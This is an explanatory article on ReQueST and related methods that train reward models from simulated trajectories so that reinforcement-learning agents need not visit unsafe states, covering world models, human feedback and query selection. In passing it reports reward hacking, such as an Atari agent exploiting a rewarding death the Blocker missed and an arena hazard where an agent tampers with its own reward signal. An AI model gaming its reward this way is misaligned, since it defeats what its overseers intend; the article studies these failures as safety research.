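# Learning reward models from hypothetical trajectories to avoid unsafe states in training

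## Why learning by trial means visiting dangerous states

Learning reward models from hypothetical trajectories is a way to train an artificial agent, such as a robot or a self-driving car, without it having to enter dangerous situations to learn that they are dangerous. A learned simulator generates behaviour that never took place, people judge that behaviour, and a neural network learns to predict their judgements. The agent acts on what the network has learned only after this training. The approach is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by acting and observing the results. The central method of this kind, ReQueST, dates from 2019.

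### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, which for a car would be its position, its speed and the road around it. The agent picks an action, such as turning the wheel, and the environment moves to the next state. The environment's dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and the agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

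A reward function assigns a number to each state, or to each transition (a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows). The agent is trained to collect as much reward as possible over a whole trajectory. Training usually begins with a policy that acts roughly at random. The algorithm makes actions more likely when high reward followed them and less likely when low reward did.

The reward function for Go is easy to write, since a program can check who won. It is much harder to write one for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A simple formula that roughly captures the task often produces an agent that scores well but does something nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. One remedy is a reward model, a neural network that learns from human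 judgements to predict how good a state or transition is. The agent then trains on these predictions instead of a hand-written reward function.

### The price of finding out

An unsafe state is one the user never wants the agent to enter. A reward function can assign such a state a very low reward, but the agent receives that reward only after entering the state. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, give the example of a car that must drive off a cliff to learn not to. In a computer game the fall does no harm, and the game restarts. When they ran a standard algorithm in a simulated arena with open edges, the agent fell more than 900 times, even in the best case, before it learned to keep away from them.

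*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) states that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will avoid a catastrophic action only if it has already tried that action or a similar one. Model-free agents learn which actions lead to high reward without learning to predict what the environment will do next. An agent that has gone over one cliff may avoid the next, but it still has to go over the first, and one fall may not be enough. In the video game Pong, the researchers gave an agent a large penalty for each catastrophe but did not block any, and the agent never stopped causing them. It kept forgetting how bad the outcomes were and had to cause more to learn it again.

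Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. In *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, a post on the website of the AI company DeepMind, Leike and Reddy (2019) single out its hardest version, in which the agent doesn't initially know how the environment works or where the unsafe states are.

No learning rule can avoid the difficulty without some further assumption or source of information. Liaw and Plaut (2025) illustrate this in *Learning When Not to Learn* with what earlier work called the Heaven or Hell problem. An agent has two actions, one that brings unlimited reward and one that brings unlimited loss. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand, so the agent can only guess.

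Liaw and Plaut analyze how far caution can protect a learning agent. In each of a series of situations, their agent can abstain, for a reward of zero, or act, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Similar situations have similar rewards. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first turn can have infinite expected regret, where regret is the shortfall against the best possible choices. They also prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret shrinks towards zero, because an agent that abstains learns nothing about what would have happened had it acted. Between these extremes, a cautious algorithm can succeed by acting only where a mistake cannot be catastrophic. An agent that must handle unfamiliar situations therefore needs information about them from another source.

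### People as the source of information

People know that driving off a cliff is dangerous without having done it, so it makes sense to ask them what an agent should avoid. But most methods that ask people for feedback ask about things the agent has already done.

Christiano and colleagues train a reward model on comparisons. Their system cuts clips of one to two seconds out of the agent's recent behaviour, shows a person two at a time and asks which is better. The network gives each moment of a clip a predicted reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is modelled as

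exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Meanwhile the agent trains on the predicted rewards and produces new behaviour, from which the system cuts new clips. With feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, the method taught agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots. The human share of the work came to between fifteen minutes and five hours.

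This method is unsuitable where mistakes cause serious harm, because the policy acts before people judge it, and the first clips come from a policy that is still acting at random. People can judge a clip of a car driving off a cliff only after a car has driven off one. Christiano and colleagues worked entirely in simulation, where that does no harm, and were not studying safe exploration. Someone could mark down a clip in which the car drifts towards the edge, and a good reward model might extrapolate from it, but nothing in the method ensures that the car stops at a near miss.

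Collecting all the human judgements early and then leaving the agent to train does not help either. Christiano and colleagues tried this, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward, because the policy moved into states that the early clips had not covered. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same volley endlessly. People therefore have to judge the agent's behaviour in each new region, which they can do only after the agent has been there. *SP3O* (2026) uses no reward model, but it still starts each round by running a policy and drawing pairs of segments from what the policy did.

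Constrained reinforcement learning treats danger separately from the task. The agent maximises its reward while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a set threshold. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri take the case in which the reward is easy to state (for a self-driving car, the time taken to reach the destination) and the cost is not, since nobody can list every aggressive lane change or risky overtaking manoeuvre. Their algorithm learns the cost from feedback between rounds of training:

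- The current policy runs for a fixed number of trajectories.
- An evaluator looks at the trajectories that contain enough states not seen before, and marks each segment unsafe if it includes even one unsafe state.
- A classifier learns from these labels which states and actions are unsafe, and the policy trains against the inferred cost.

In seven of eleven benchmark tasks, the resulting policy came within about 80% of the performance of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. The labels came from a script with access to the true cost, so the experiments don't show how well the method would handle human error.

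Training can produce a safe policy without being safe itself. Chirra and colleagues report that in their driving scenarios the untrained policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have had to mark every long segment unsafe, and the classifier would have learned nothing from those labels. They therefore asked for a label at every step. They also took a cost function learned with one simulated robot and used it to train a robot with a different body, without new feedback. This saves the evaluator time, but the cost function came from violations the first robot had already committed, and the second robot still learned by acting.

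In the method of Saunders and colleagues, a human overseer sees the current state and the agent's proposed action at every step. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the overseer replaces it with a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate the overseer's stored decisions and eventually takes over. In their tests on Atari games, the human phase lasted 4 or 4.5 hours (they give both figures). Where the catastrophe was simple, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, the agent never caused one and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the player can die in more varied ways, the method cut deaths on the first level by a factor of fifty but did not eliminate them. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed badly in that game. After 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where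 it could die in a way that earned extra points, and the Blocker did not block the move because its training data contained nothing similar.

This is the only one of the three approaches that aims at no catastrophes during training, and its cost is human attention. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time needed as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes the Blocker must see.

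For Pong that was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, a little over four hours. The total depends mostly on the middle term, the ratio. A fresh agent attempts catastrophes often, but once the Pong agent had learned to avoid them, the ratio rose to around 100,000. If the agent had avoided them that well from the start, the same labelling would have taken 110 days. The rarer the danger, the longer someone has to watch for it. Later work has reduced this burden but not removed it. According to the robot-learning paper *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods with a human in the loop still generally rely on the operator to watch the robot and decide when to step in. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes continuous oversight as an infeasible load for most purposes.

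Two of the remedies that Saunders and colleagues suggest point towards using hypothetical trajectories. One is to have the agent seek out catastrophes early, so that the overseer sees more of them per hour. The other is to use model-based agents, which learn to predict how the environment will behave. Such an agent could explore only the safe regions, build a good model of the world and work out which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid some substances that no human has ever been exposed to.

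### The ReQueST setting and loop

ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization", joins these two ideas by searching for catastrophes inside a learned model. Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, and Shane Legg and Jan Leike of DeepMind introduced it in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020.

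The agent does not know the dynamics, the reward function or which states are unsafe. The agent will be deployed in an environment with the same dynamics as the training environment, but it may start in different states, so the reward model must be accurate even in states that training might never have reached. The only help available is a user who can judge transitions. Because the user's time is valuable, the method should request as few judgments as possible.

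Other approaches to safe exploration require a list of the unsafe states, a constraint written as a program, or a policy already known to be safe. Rahtz and colleagues say they assume only that a human can recognise when a trajectory contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. This is a weaker assumption than requiring people to specify in advance what is unsafe, because most people could recognise dangerous driving on video but few could write a function to detect it.

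The method runs in five steps:

1. Record behaviour in the real environment and train a learned simulator on the recordings, which need no rewards or labels.
2. Use the simulator to generate hypothetical trajectories, favouring those that seem most useful to have judged.
3. Show them to the user, who labels each transition as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train the reward model on all the labels so far, then return to step 2, until the user is satisfied with what the model predicts.
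5. Deploy an agent that uses the simulator to look ahead and picks the actions whose predicted consequences score highest on the reward model.

From step 2 to step 4, the agent does not act in the real environment. In the hypothetical trajectories, the car can go over the cliff as often as is useful, and the user sees a video of it each time. The reward model also covers more than the Blocker, because it describes the whole task as well as its dangers.

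Step 1 is the weak point because Reddy and colleagues made their recordings with random policies, which can wander into unsafe states. They reply that one set of recordings can serve any number of later tasks, so the recording need not be repeated for each one, and that careful human demonstrations could replace the random behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues later used such demonstrations.

### The tasks that researchers use to test the method

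In the simplest test, the agent is a point on a square map. Its state is a pair of coordinates, and its action is a small move in any direction. A round goal lies towards the lower left and a round trap towards the upper right. The agent starts next to the goal in training and next to the trap in the final test, so if it learns only from its own training runs, it will rarely have encountered the trap.

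Car Racing is a game from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. The agent sees a small colour image of the track from above and controls steering, accelerator and brake. It gains reward for each new patch of road and loses some for leaving the road, which counts as unsafe. Kazantzidis and colleagues added a harder version with potholes and other cars.

Rahtz and colleagues built a 3D arena that the agent sees in first person. The agent has to eat three apples by walking up to them, two in the open and one behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls and the agent can fall off the side. The dangerous-blocks version represents a subtler hazard, in which an agent interferes with its own reward signal. The distance between two red blocks sets the reward that a conventional agent receives, and touching either block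 counts as unsafe. Both versions come in three sizes, and the danger is harder to avoid in smaller arenas.

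## The learned simulator that generates hypothetical behaviour

The learned simulator in ReQueST takes a starting state and a series of actions and predicts the states that follow, one step at a time. People can label a danger only if the simulator depicts it recognisably, so the method depends on how the simulator works and on the content of the recordings it learned from.

### The trajectory likelihood

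Reddy and colleagues treat the simulator as a probability model. It assigns a likelihood to any trajectory τ, with states s₀ to s_T and actions a₀, a₁, and so on between them:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for every step from t = 0 to t = T − 1, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The term p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state. In a driving game, the car is more likely to start on the track than in the far corner of the map. Each term p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the dynamics model's probability of the next state, given the current state and action. If the driver steers left, the car has a high probability of moving slightly left and a near-zero probability of jumping across the map. Because the terms are multiplied, a single step with near-zero probability makes the whole trajectory improbable, even if every other step is ordinary.

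The formula has no term for how likely an agent is to choose each action. If a policy picks actions uniformly at random, the action probabilities multiply to the same constant for every trajectory of a given length, and the proportional sign absorbs it. This omission is useful for finding dangers because it lets the simulator generate behaviour that no sensible driver would produce. For example, a trajectory in which a car turns off the road for no reason loses likelihood only if it includes movements that a car could not make.

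Training adjusts the simulator's parameters to maximise the likelihood of the recorded trajectories. For the point on the square map, Reddy and colleagues instead wrote the dynamics by hand, with the next position equal to the current position plus the move and some Gaussian noise. They could not do this for Car Racing, where a state is an image.

### The Car Racing simulator

For Car Racing they used a design that Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, had already tested on the same game. The conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), describes the same procedure, which starts by recording 10,000 runs of the game under a random policy. Two networks then learn from the recordings, first one that compresses images and then one that predicts what comes next. Together they generate a trajectory as follows:

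1. **Compress the image.** Each frame has 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values, or 12,288 numbers. An encoder reduces these to a code, z, of only 32 numbers, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. The pair is a variational autoencoder. It learns by minimising the difference between each frame and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution.
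2. **Keep track of the past.** A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is moving. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, takes in each code and action and updates a hidden state, h, of 256 numbers that summarises what has happened so far.
3. **Predict the next code.** The network outputs a probability distribution over the next code, and the simulator draws a sample from it.
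4. **Repeat.** The sampled code becomes the input for the next step. The decoder turns the series of codes into a video that a person can watch.

The distribution in step 3 is a mixture of five bell curves:

p(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ) = w₁N(μ₁, σ₁²) + … + w₅N(μ₅, σ₅²)

Here N(μ, σ²) is a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, and the weights w add up to 1. The network outputs the weights, centres and spreads. It does not model correlations between the 32 numbers in the code.

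A mixture suits worlds in which one of several distinct things may happen. Ha and Schmidhuber also built a simulator of a scene from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. At any moment a monster either throws one or does not, and different curves in the mixture can represent the two outcomes. When they set the randomness of the sampling very low, the simulated monsters never threw a fireball, whatever the player did, which shows that a simulator can leave out a danger present in the recordings it learned from.

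The compression step can also lose important details, because the encoder learns without rewards and can't distinguish them from unimportant ones. In Doom it reproduced the unimportant brick pattern on the side walls, but in Car Racing it failed to reproduce the road tiles that the game rewards the player for reaching.

This simulator is tiny by current standards. The autoencoder has about 4.3 million parameters and the recurrent network about 0.4 million, and each trained in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

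### The 3D simulator

The arena that Rahtz and colleagues built is harder to predict, because the whole view changes whenever the agent turns. In their simulator, an encoder turns all the frames of the episode so far into a hidden state, a recurrent network updates this state for each new action, and a decoder turns any hidden state into a 96 × 72 pixel image. The decoder has 28 million of the simulator's roughly 50 million parameters.

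The components learn together from a single error, the squared difference between predicted and recorded pixels. The training procedure picks six moments in each recorded trajectory and predicts the 150 steps after each one, about two and a half seconds, using the actions the person took. To save memory, it turns only ten of those 150 predictions, chosen at random, into images and compares them with the recorded frames.

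Each prediction is the input to the next, so a network trained only on single steps can be accurate at each step and still drift as small errors build up. Measuring errors many steps ahead during training penalises the drift directly, and Rahtz and colleagues credit this with keeping long sequences coherent.

Some of the simulator's videos were blurry, apples flickered in and out of existence, and in some long sequences the scene dissolved into a jumble of colours. These faults made the videos harder to judge and also misled the agent when it planned. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that the simulator's architecture caused them. The squared-error loss may also contribute, although they do not mention it. When several futures are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average, and an average of different images looks blurred.

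The simulator also had to fill in anything it had not been shown, so if the red blocks were out of view in the first frame, it placed them in arbitrary positions. The researchers avoided this by restricting the agent's starting positions in the dangerous-blocks arenas and always facing it towards the centre.

Training took about two weeks on eight graphics processors, and the researchers trained a separate simulator for each of the six versions of the arena.

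### Data, checks and scaling

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each recording 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames, for the simulator. This took 160 person-hours, sixteen times the 10 person-hours people spent labelling the simulator's output for the reward model.

The contractors' instructions were to explore rather than eat apples, visiting every part of the arena, including the edges, looking at objects from many angles and distances, varying how they moved, and never falling off or touching a block. They steered with a keyboard, which allows only a few distinct actions, whereas the agent can move and turn by any amount. The software therefore varied the strength of each key press at random, so that the simulator would learn the effects of the full range of actions.

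The work was dull, and some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line for much of a recording. To find out how common this was, the researchers watched grids of videos at high speed and counted how often each person pressed nothing or changed direction. They also used the environment's reward signal to check that enough recordings showed an apple being eaten. This signal does not exist outside a computer game, so they suggest training classifiers to recognise the important situations instead.

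Rahtz and colleagues tested the finished simulator in two ways. They gave it the starting frames and actions from held-back recordings and compared its predictions with what had happened. They also moved around inside it using the keyboard, which let them try things those recordings might not cover, such as stepping backwards off the edge. In principle, a good enough simulator would let people watch the finished agent act in simulation before deploying it. The team says its own simulator was not good enough for this, because it did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely.

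To see how quality depends on the amount of data, they generated 100,000 trajectories with random actions and trained 20 simulators on different fractions of them. One, trained on 1,600 trajectories, did not train properly, and they left it out. Among the rest, the prediction error followed a power law, which has the form

error ≈ c × N^(−k),

where N is the number of trajectories and c and k are constants. Under such a law, each doubling of the data reduces the error by the same proportion, and there is no threshold below which quality suddenly collapses. Rahtz and colleagues also judged that the gains level off at around 100,000 trajectories. Even the simulator trained on all of them sometimes produced blurred or dissolving scenes, which is why they blame the architecture more than the amount of data.

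This experiment used recordings of random actions and measured pixel error, not the safety of an agent that relied on the simulator, so it doesn't show how many careful human recordings a safe agent needs. Simpler worlds seem to need far fewer recordings. In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues built a Car Racing simulator from 600 recordings of a person playing, and they also tried much smaller sets.

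### Where the recordings come from

Someone or something has to act in the real environment to make the simulator's recordings, and researchers have proposed three sources.

Random policies are the easiest to use, and Ha and Schmidhuber used them, as did Reddy and colleagues. In a dangerous environment, they can do more harm than the training that ReQueST is meant to replace. In the cliff-edge arena, an agent that moved at random fell off in about half of its test episodes. At that rate, recording 15,000 trajectories would cause around 7,500 falls, roughly eight times as many as the standard algorithm had in its best case. The comparison is rough, because a simulator might need fewer recordings, but it shows that a learned simulator doesn't make training safe if the recordings come from an agent that hasn't learned what to avoid.

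Random behaviour also leaves much of a complicated environment unexplored. Ha and Schmidhuber say it was enough for their simple tasks, but that in harder environments an agent reaches some places only after it has learned how to get there. They propose alternating between training the agent and recording its behaviour, and Reddy and colleagues suggest something similar for visually complex environments. Both proposals put a partly trained agent back into the real environment, which again risks unsafe states during training.

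Careful human exploration avoids most of the harm, but not all. In the experiments of Rahtz and colleagues, every unsafe event during training was a contractor's mistake. They admit they did not try very hard to prevent these mistakes, and suggest rewarding contractors for being careful. Another option is to record people doing work they would be doing anyway, which adds no new accidents.

This source is limited when few people have the skill, as with flying a helicopter safely, because researchers cannot divide the work among hundreds of contractors as they could for walking around a virtual arena. Rahtz and colleagues argue that general exploration would not be enough for helicopter aerobatics, because the aircraft behaves differently during the manoeuvres and only recordings of the manoeuvres would show this. They suggest that pretraining on unlabelled data could reduce the burden of collecting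 data for some tasks, and large video models already learn this way.

Using records of past failures causes no new harm, but they exist only for dangers that someone has recorded. A dynamics model also needs the actions, so a video of a car crash is of limited use without the steering and braking that led up to it. Kazantzidis and colleagues also suggest producing such records deliberately by staging mild versions of an accident, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers. They concede that plentiful past examples are not always available outside large industrial laboratories, especially for complex tasks such as flying a helicopter.

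### Can a simulator show a danger that its recordings lack?

Recordings of careful behaviour are safer to collect, but they contain fewer images of what the agent must avoid. If they contain none, it isn't obvious that people can still teach the agent about the danger.

The experiments of Reddy and colleagues don't show whether a learned simulator can generate unsafe states that are missing from its training data. On the square map, they wrote the dynamics by hand, including the trap, so the simulator didn't have to learn it from recordings. In a test with handwritten digits, the training environment showed only 5 to 9 and the final test only 0 to 4, but the researchers had trained the image generator on all ten digits, which they say simplified their experiments. Their Car Racing recordings came from random driving, which can leave the road, so they may already have included unsafe states.

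Rahtz and colleagues deleted every recording in which a contractor had fallen off the edge or touched a block, then repeated the whole process. They trained a new simulator on the remaining recordings, generated new videos with it, collected new judgements from contractors and trained new reward models. Retraining the simulator alone would not have been enough, because the old judgements were of videos from a simulator trained on recordings that included accidents. In both kinds of arena, the resulting agents were about as safe as the originals.

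The likely reason is that people do not need to see the accident. The contractors had instructions to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge or to a block, so the reward model learned to avoid a strip of states around each danger. Careful explorers had recorded plenty of those states by walking near the edges without falling. The test therefore supports only the claim that a simulator can do without recordings of an accident if the approach to the accident is visible and takes some time.

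Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers come on suddenly. When a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, nothing is wrong until the grippers open. They suggest recording the robot as it drops plastic cups, in the hope that the simulator will generalise to porcelain. Alternatively, the agent might avoid the bad outcome by staying close to behaviour that people rated highly, which here means keeping its grippers closed. They note that this second approach would not work in the dangerous-blocks arena, where the blocks are on the way to the apples and the agent has to learn to go around them.

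Kazantzidis and colleagues take the opposite position on what to record. They argue that a good simulator needs wide coverage of states and actions, so the recordings should include past failures or staged unsafe behaviour as well as safe behaviour. Their own 600 recordings were mostly careful driving, with some deliberately unsafe actions to stand in for past failures. They did not try removing the unsafe recordings, so their position rests on the argument about coverage. The only direct test is the one by Rahtz and colleagues.

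In a footnote, Kazantzidis and colleagues say that where a danger is catastrophic, such as a cliff, they count the states near it as the unsafe ones, and that people can record those states under controlled conditions. Both groups would therefore record the approach to a cliff but not the fall, so their positions are closer than they first appear.

They differ over dangers that an agent can survive, where the case for recording failures is stronger. In the harder version of Car Racing, hitting another car can push the agent's car into a pothole. A simulator trained only on clean driving has no examples of collisions, so it has no basis for predicting the second accident. This may not matter if the user only wants the agent to keep away from other cars, but it does if the agent has to choose between two bad options, because the agent then needs to know how bad each one is.

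### Sharing the cost across tasks

Reddy and colleagues defend random recordings by arguing that later tasks can reuse them, which treats the harm as happening only once. If making the recordings causes C visits to unsafe states and the simulator then serves n tasks, the average is C/n visits per task, which shrinks as n grows. Ordinary reinforcement learning would cause new unsafe visits for each task.

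This argument is reasonable when C consists of minor harms, such as scratches on a robot. It is much weaker when even a single visit to C is unacceptable, because spreading the harm over many tasks lowers the average but not the total. For example, a delivery company could accept a dented bumper to get a simulator that it will use for years, but it could not accept a death.

The argument also assumes that the later tasks have the same dynamics, and a small change in the environment may break this assumption. Rahtz and colleagues trained separate simulators even for arenas that differed only in size. They do not rule out that one simulator could have covered all six, but their work gives no example of reuse across environments.

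A new task may depend on things that the first simulator left out, even in the same world. For example, an agent learning helicopter aerobatics needs a simulator trained on aerobatics, not just on level flight. Compression can cause the same problem, because an encoder trained without any task in mind may drop details that a later task needs. Ha and Schmidhuber say that an encoder trained alongside reward prediction might keep the details that matter for a task, such as road tiles. However, they add that it might then need retraining for each new task, and a simulator tuned this way is harder to share between tasks.

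Nobody in this line of work has yet trained one simulator and used it for a series of different tasks. Kazantzidis and colleagues come closest. They report using the same simulator for all the reward-learning methods they compared in Car Racing, but the task was always to drive quickly and stay on the road.

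## Choosing which behaviour to ask about

A learned simulator can generate far more behaviour than anyone could watch, and labelling most of it would improve the reward model very little. If a Car Racing clip shows the car creeping over road it has already covered, the user labels every step neutral and the reward model barely changes. ReQueST therefore searches for useful trajectories by scoring each candidate with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful labelling it would be.

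### The value of information

The ideal score is the value of information, a concept that Reddy and colleagues take from the statistician Leonard Savage. For a trajectory, it is the amount by which the deployed agent would improve if the user labelled that trajectory and the reward model learned from the labels. Let D be the labels collected so far, and let V(D) be the true reward that an agent earns in deployment when it follows a reward model trained on D. If y stands for the user's labels of trajectory τ, then

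VOI(τ) = E_y[V(D ∪ {(τ, y)})] − V(D),

where E_y is the average over the answers the user might give, weighted by how likely each one is.

By this definition, a label has no value if it doesn't change the agent's behaviour, even if it corrects a large error. There is no need to correct a mistake about a corner of the map that the agent will never approach, but a label that keeps the agent out of the trap is very valuable.

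Computing this is infeasible for even one trajectory, because each possible answer requires retraining the reward model, training an agent on it and measuring the agent's performance. A Car Racing query has 50 transitions with three possible labels each, which makes 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible answers. The search would also have to repeat the calculation for every candidate trajectory.

More computing power would not be enough to measure V, because the method has no information about the states in which the deployed agent will start and therefore has no test environment. Reddy and colleagues instead use four simpler scores, three that they regard as rough substitutes for the value of information and a fourth that they include because it helps in practice.

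### The four acquisition functions

ReQueST's reward model is an ensemble of four neural networks trained on the same labels from different random starting weights. For each transition, each network estimates the probabilities that the user would call it good, unsafe or neutral. To get the predicted reward, R̂, the model averages the four sets of probabilities, multiplies each class's average by a fixed reward for that class, and adds the results.

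One score measures how much the networks disagree:

J_u(τ) = average over the transitions in τ of ¼ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is the set of probabilities from network i, and p̄ is the mean of all four. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = Σ_c pᵢ(c) × ln(pᵢ(c) / p̄(c)),

with the sum running over the classes c. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

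Suppose the four networks give a transition an unsafe probability of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, with neutral as the only other class. The mean is 0.5. For a network that says 0.9, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37.

A network that outputs 0.1 has the same divergence by symmetry, so the average is also about 0.37 nats (the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). If all four networks output 0.5, the mean is still 0.5, but every divergence is zero. On the square map, an unsafe transition has a reward of −10 and a neutral one a reward of 0, so the predicted reward is −5 in both cases and only the disagreement score differs.

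When some networks predict 0.9 and others 0.1, the existing labels are compatible with both predictions, and another label should help to decide between them. When all four predict 0.5, the networks agree, perhaps because users labelled similar transitions both ways, and another label would probably add little.

Disagreement has a blind spot, however. Four networks trained on the same labels can all be confidently wrong in the same way, and then the score is close to zero exactly where a label is most needed. The next score addresses one form of this problem by searching for the highest predicted reward:

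J₊(τ) = Σ R̂(s, a, s′),

summed over all the transitions in the trajectory, from state s through action a to state s′. If the model overrates some states by mistake, this search tends to find them, and the user can label the reward hacking neutral or unsafe before any agent has done it.

The opposite search looks for the lowest predicted reward:

J₋(τ) = −J₊(τ)

One score favours trajectories with low predicted reward, in order to collect examples of unsafe states, which are rare in ordinary behaviour. A classifier trained on hundreds of neutral transitions and three unsafe ones can fit its data well but still recognise danger poorly. The queries also let the user check whether the states the model rates as terrible really are. Reddy and colleagues do not consider this score a substitute for the value of information, but they keep it because it helps balance the numbers of good, unsafe and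 neutral examples.

The last score measures novelty, or how far a trajectory is from those the user has already labelled:

J_n(τ) = average over labelled trajectories τ′ of d(τ, τ′)

d(τ, τ′) = average over pairs of states s in τ and s′ in τ′ of −exp(−‖f(s) − f(s′)‖)

f is the simulator's encoder, and ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖ is the distance between the codes of the two states. The term is −1 for identical states and rises towards 0 as they move apart, reaching −0.37 at a distance of 1 and −0.007 at a distance of 5. The score therefore gives a strong incentive to move away from familiar states but hardly distinguishes far states from very far ones. Reddy and colleagues call it a naive substitute for the value of information, but a useful one early in training, when disagreement between the networks is still an unreliable guide.

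In each round, the search produces one trajectory for each of the four scores, with a penalty for unrealistic trajectories. Reddy and colleagues mention that the scores could be combined, for example to find trajectories that are both novel and highly rated, but they kept them separate for simplicity.

The queries also show the user what the reward model has learned. A user can reasonably stop labelling when the clips with the highest predicted reward look good, those with the lowest look dangerous, and those on which the networks' predictions differ most are also hard for a person to judge. If the predictions still differ on clips that anyone could judge at a glance, the model needs more labels.

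### How the queries move across the map

On the square map, each query is a single move from the starting point to a position chosen by the search. The researchers switched off the realism penalty for this test, so the new position can be any distance from the start.

Training begins with a few labelled demonstrations that wander to the goal. Almost all of their states are neutral, a few at the end are good, and none is in the trap. At first the queries are spread fairly evenly over the map, but those with the highest predicted reward are in the upper right corner. The demonstrations contained neutral states in the lower left and good ones a little further up and to the right, so the networks extrapolated that states further in that direction would be even better. An agent trained at this point would have continued past the goal. The user labels the positions in the corner neutral, which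 corrects the error.

A few rounds later, the four kinds of query have separated:

- The highest-reward queries gather inside the goal and the lowest-reward queries inside the trap, which fixes the location of each.
- The disagreement queries line up along the edges of both regions, where one more label does most to settle their shape.
- The novelty queries move out to the corners of the map and establish that neither region extends that far.

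In Car Racing, the queries are 50-step videos. The highest-reward video shows the car driving along the road and taking a bend, and the lowest-reward video shows it leaving the road as fast as it can. In the disagreement video, the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down. The novelty video shows a stationary car, because the car was moving in nearly all the labelled clips.

### Testing the choice of queries

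A search of this kind is only worthwhile if it works better than showing people random output from the simulator. Reddy and colleagues compared the two in three tests, each with a simulated user, a program that answers from the true reward function. The random queries were random controls in Car Racing, random positions on the map in the navigation test, and random generated images in the handwritten-digit test, where the user labels each image with the digit it shows.

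In Car Racing, the agent trained on searched queries earned significantly more true reward. On the map and in the digit test, the searched queries mainly sped up learning. This difference probably arises because random positions eventually cover the map, a small square with two round regions, while random controls in Car Racing may seldom produce skilful driving or a clear departure from the road.

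To find out how much each score contributes, the researchers repeated the tests with one of the four removed at a time. The results depended on the domain:

- **Handwritten digits.** This test uses only disagreement and novelty, since a single classification has no sequence of rewards to maximise. Performance fell without the disagreement queries. Removing the novelty queries hurt at first but helped later, because these queries kept returning to images that looked like the same few digits.
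- **The square map.** Removing the disagreement queries hurt performance. Removing any one of the other three made no difference.
- **Car Racing.** The largest loss came from removing the lowest-reward queries, which supply the examples of leaving the road.

The Car Racing result is the most important of these for an agent that has to learn about danger. It suggests that when unsafe states are rare, deliberately searching for them helps more than searching for behaviour the networks are uncertain about. Reddy and colleagues suggest that disagreement works best where the networks' uncertainty is easy to estimate accurately, as on the map.

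The removal test can't show that a score is useless, because another score may serve the same purpose. On the map, the highest-reward queries exposed a clear case of reward hacking, yet removing them did no harm. The novelty queries also go to the corners, so they may well have corrected the same mistake. Nobody reported what happens when two or three scores are removed together.

Each result comes from three runs with different random seeds. The simulated user never hesitates, so difficult questions are no harder for it to answer than easy ones. With real people, the disagreement queries might do worse than in these tests, since they often show cases on the boundary between safe and unsafe, where human judgements are least consistent.

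### Earlier work on choosing questions

Research on how to choose questions for a reward model, known as active reward learning, is older than ReQueST. Most early methods used reward functions simple enough that a program could keep track of every plausible version. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of trajectories for a self-driving car. As in ReQueST, an optimiser created the trajectories from scratch, within the limits of how the car can move. In simulated driving, the method learned the reward faster than methods that chose questions at random or from existing trajectories. The team also tested it with real people.

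Their reward function is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the situation, such as the distance to another car. The method maintains a probability distribution over the possible weights, and each answer reduces the probability of weights that conflict with it. The method searches for the pair of trajectories for which even the less informative answer would remove the most probability. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) keeps this objective, called volume removal, but creates several questions at a time so that the person doesn't have to wait for the computer to work out each one.

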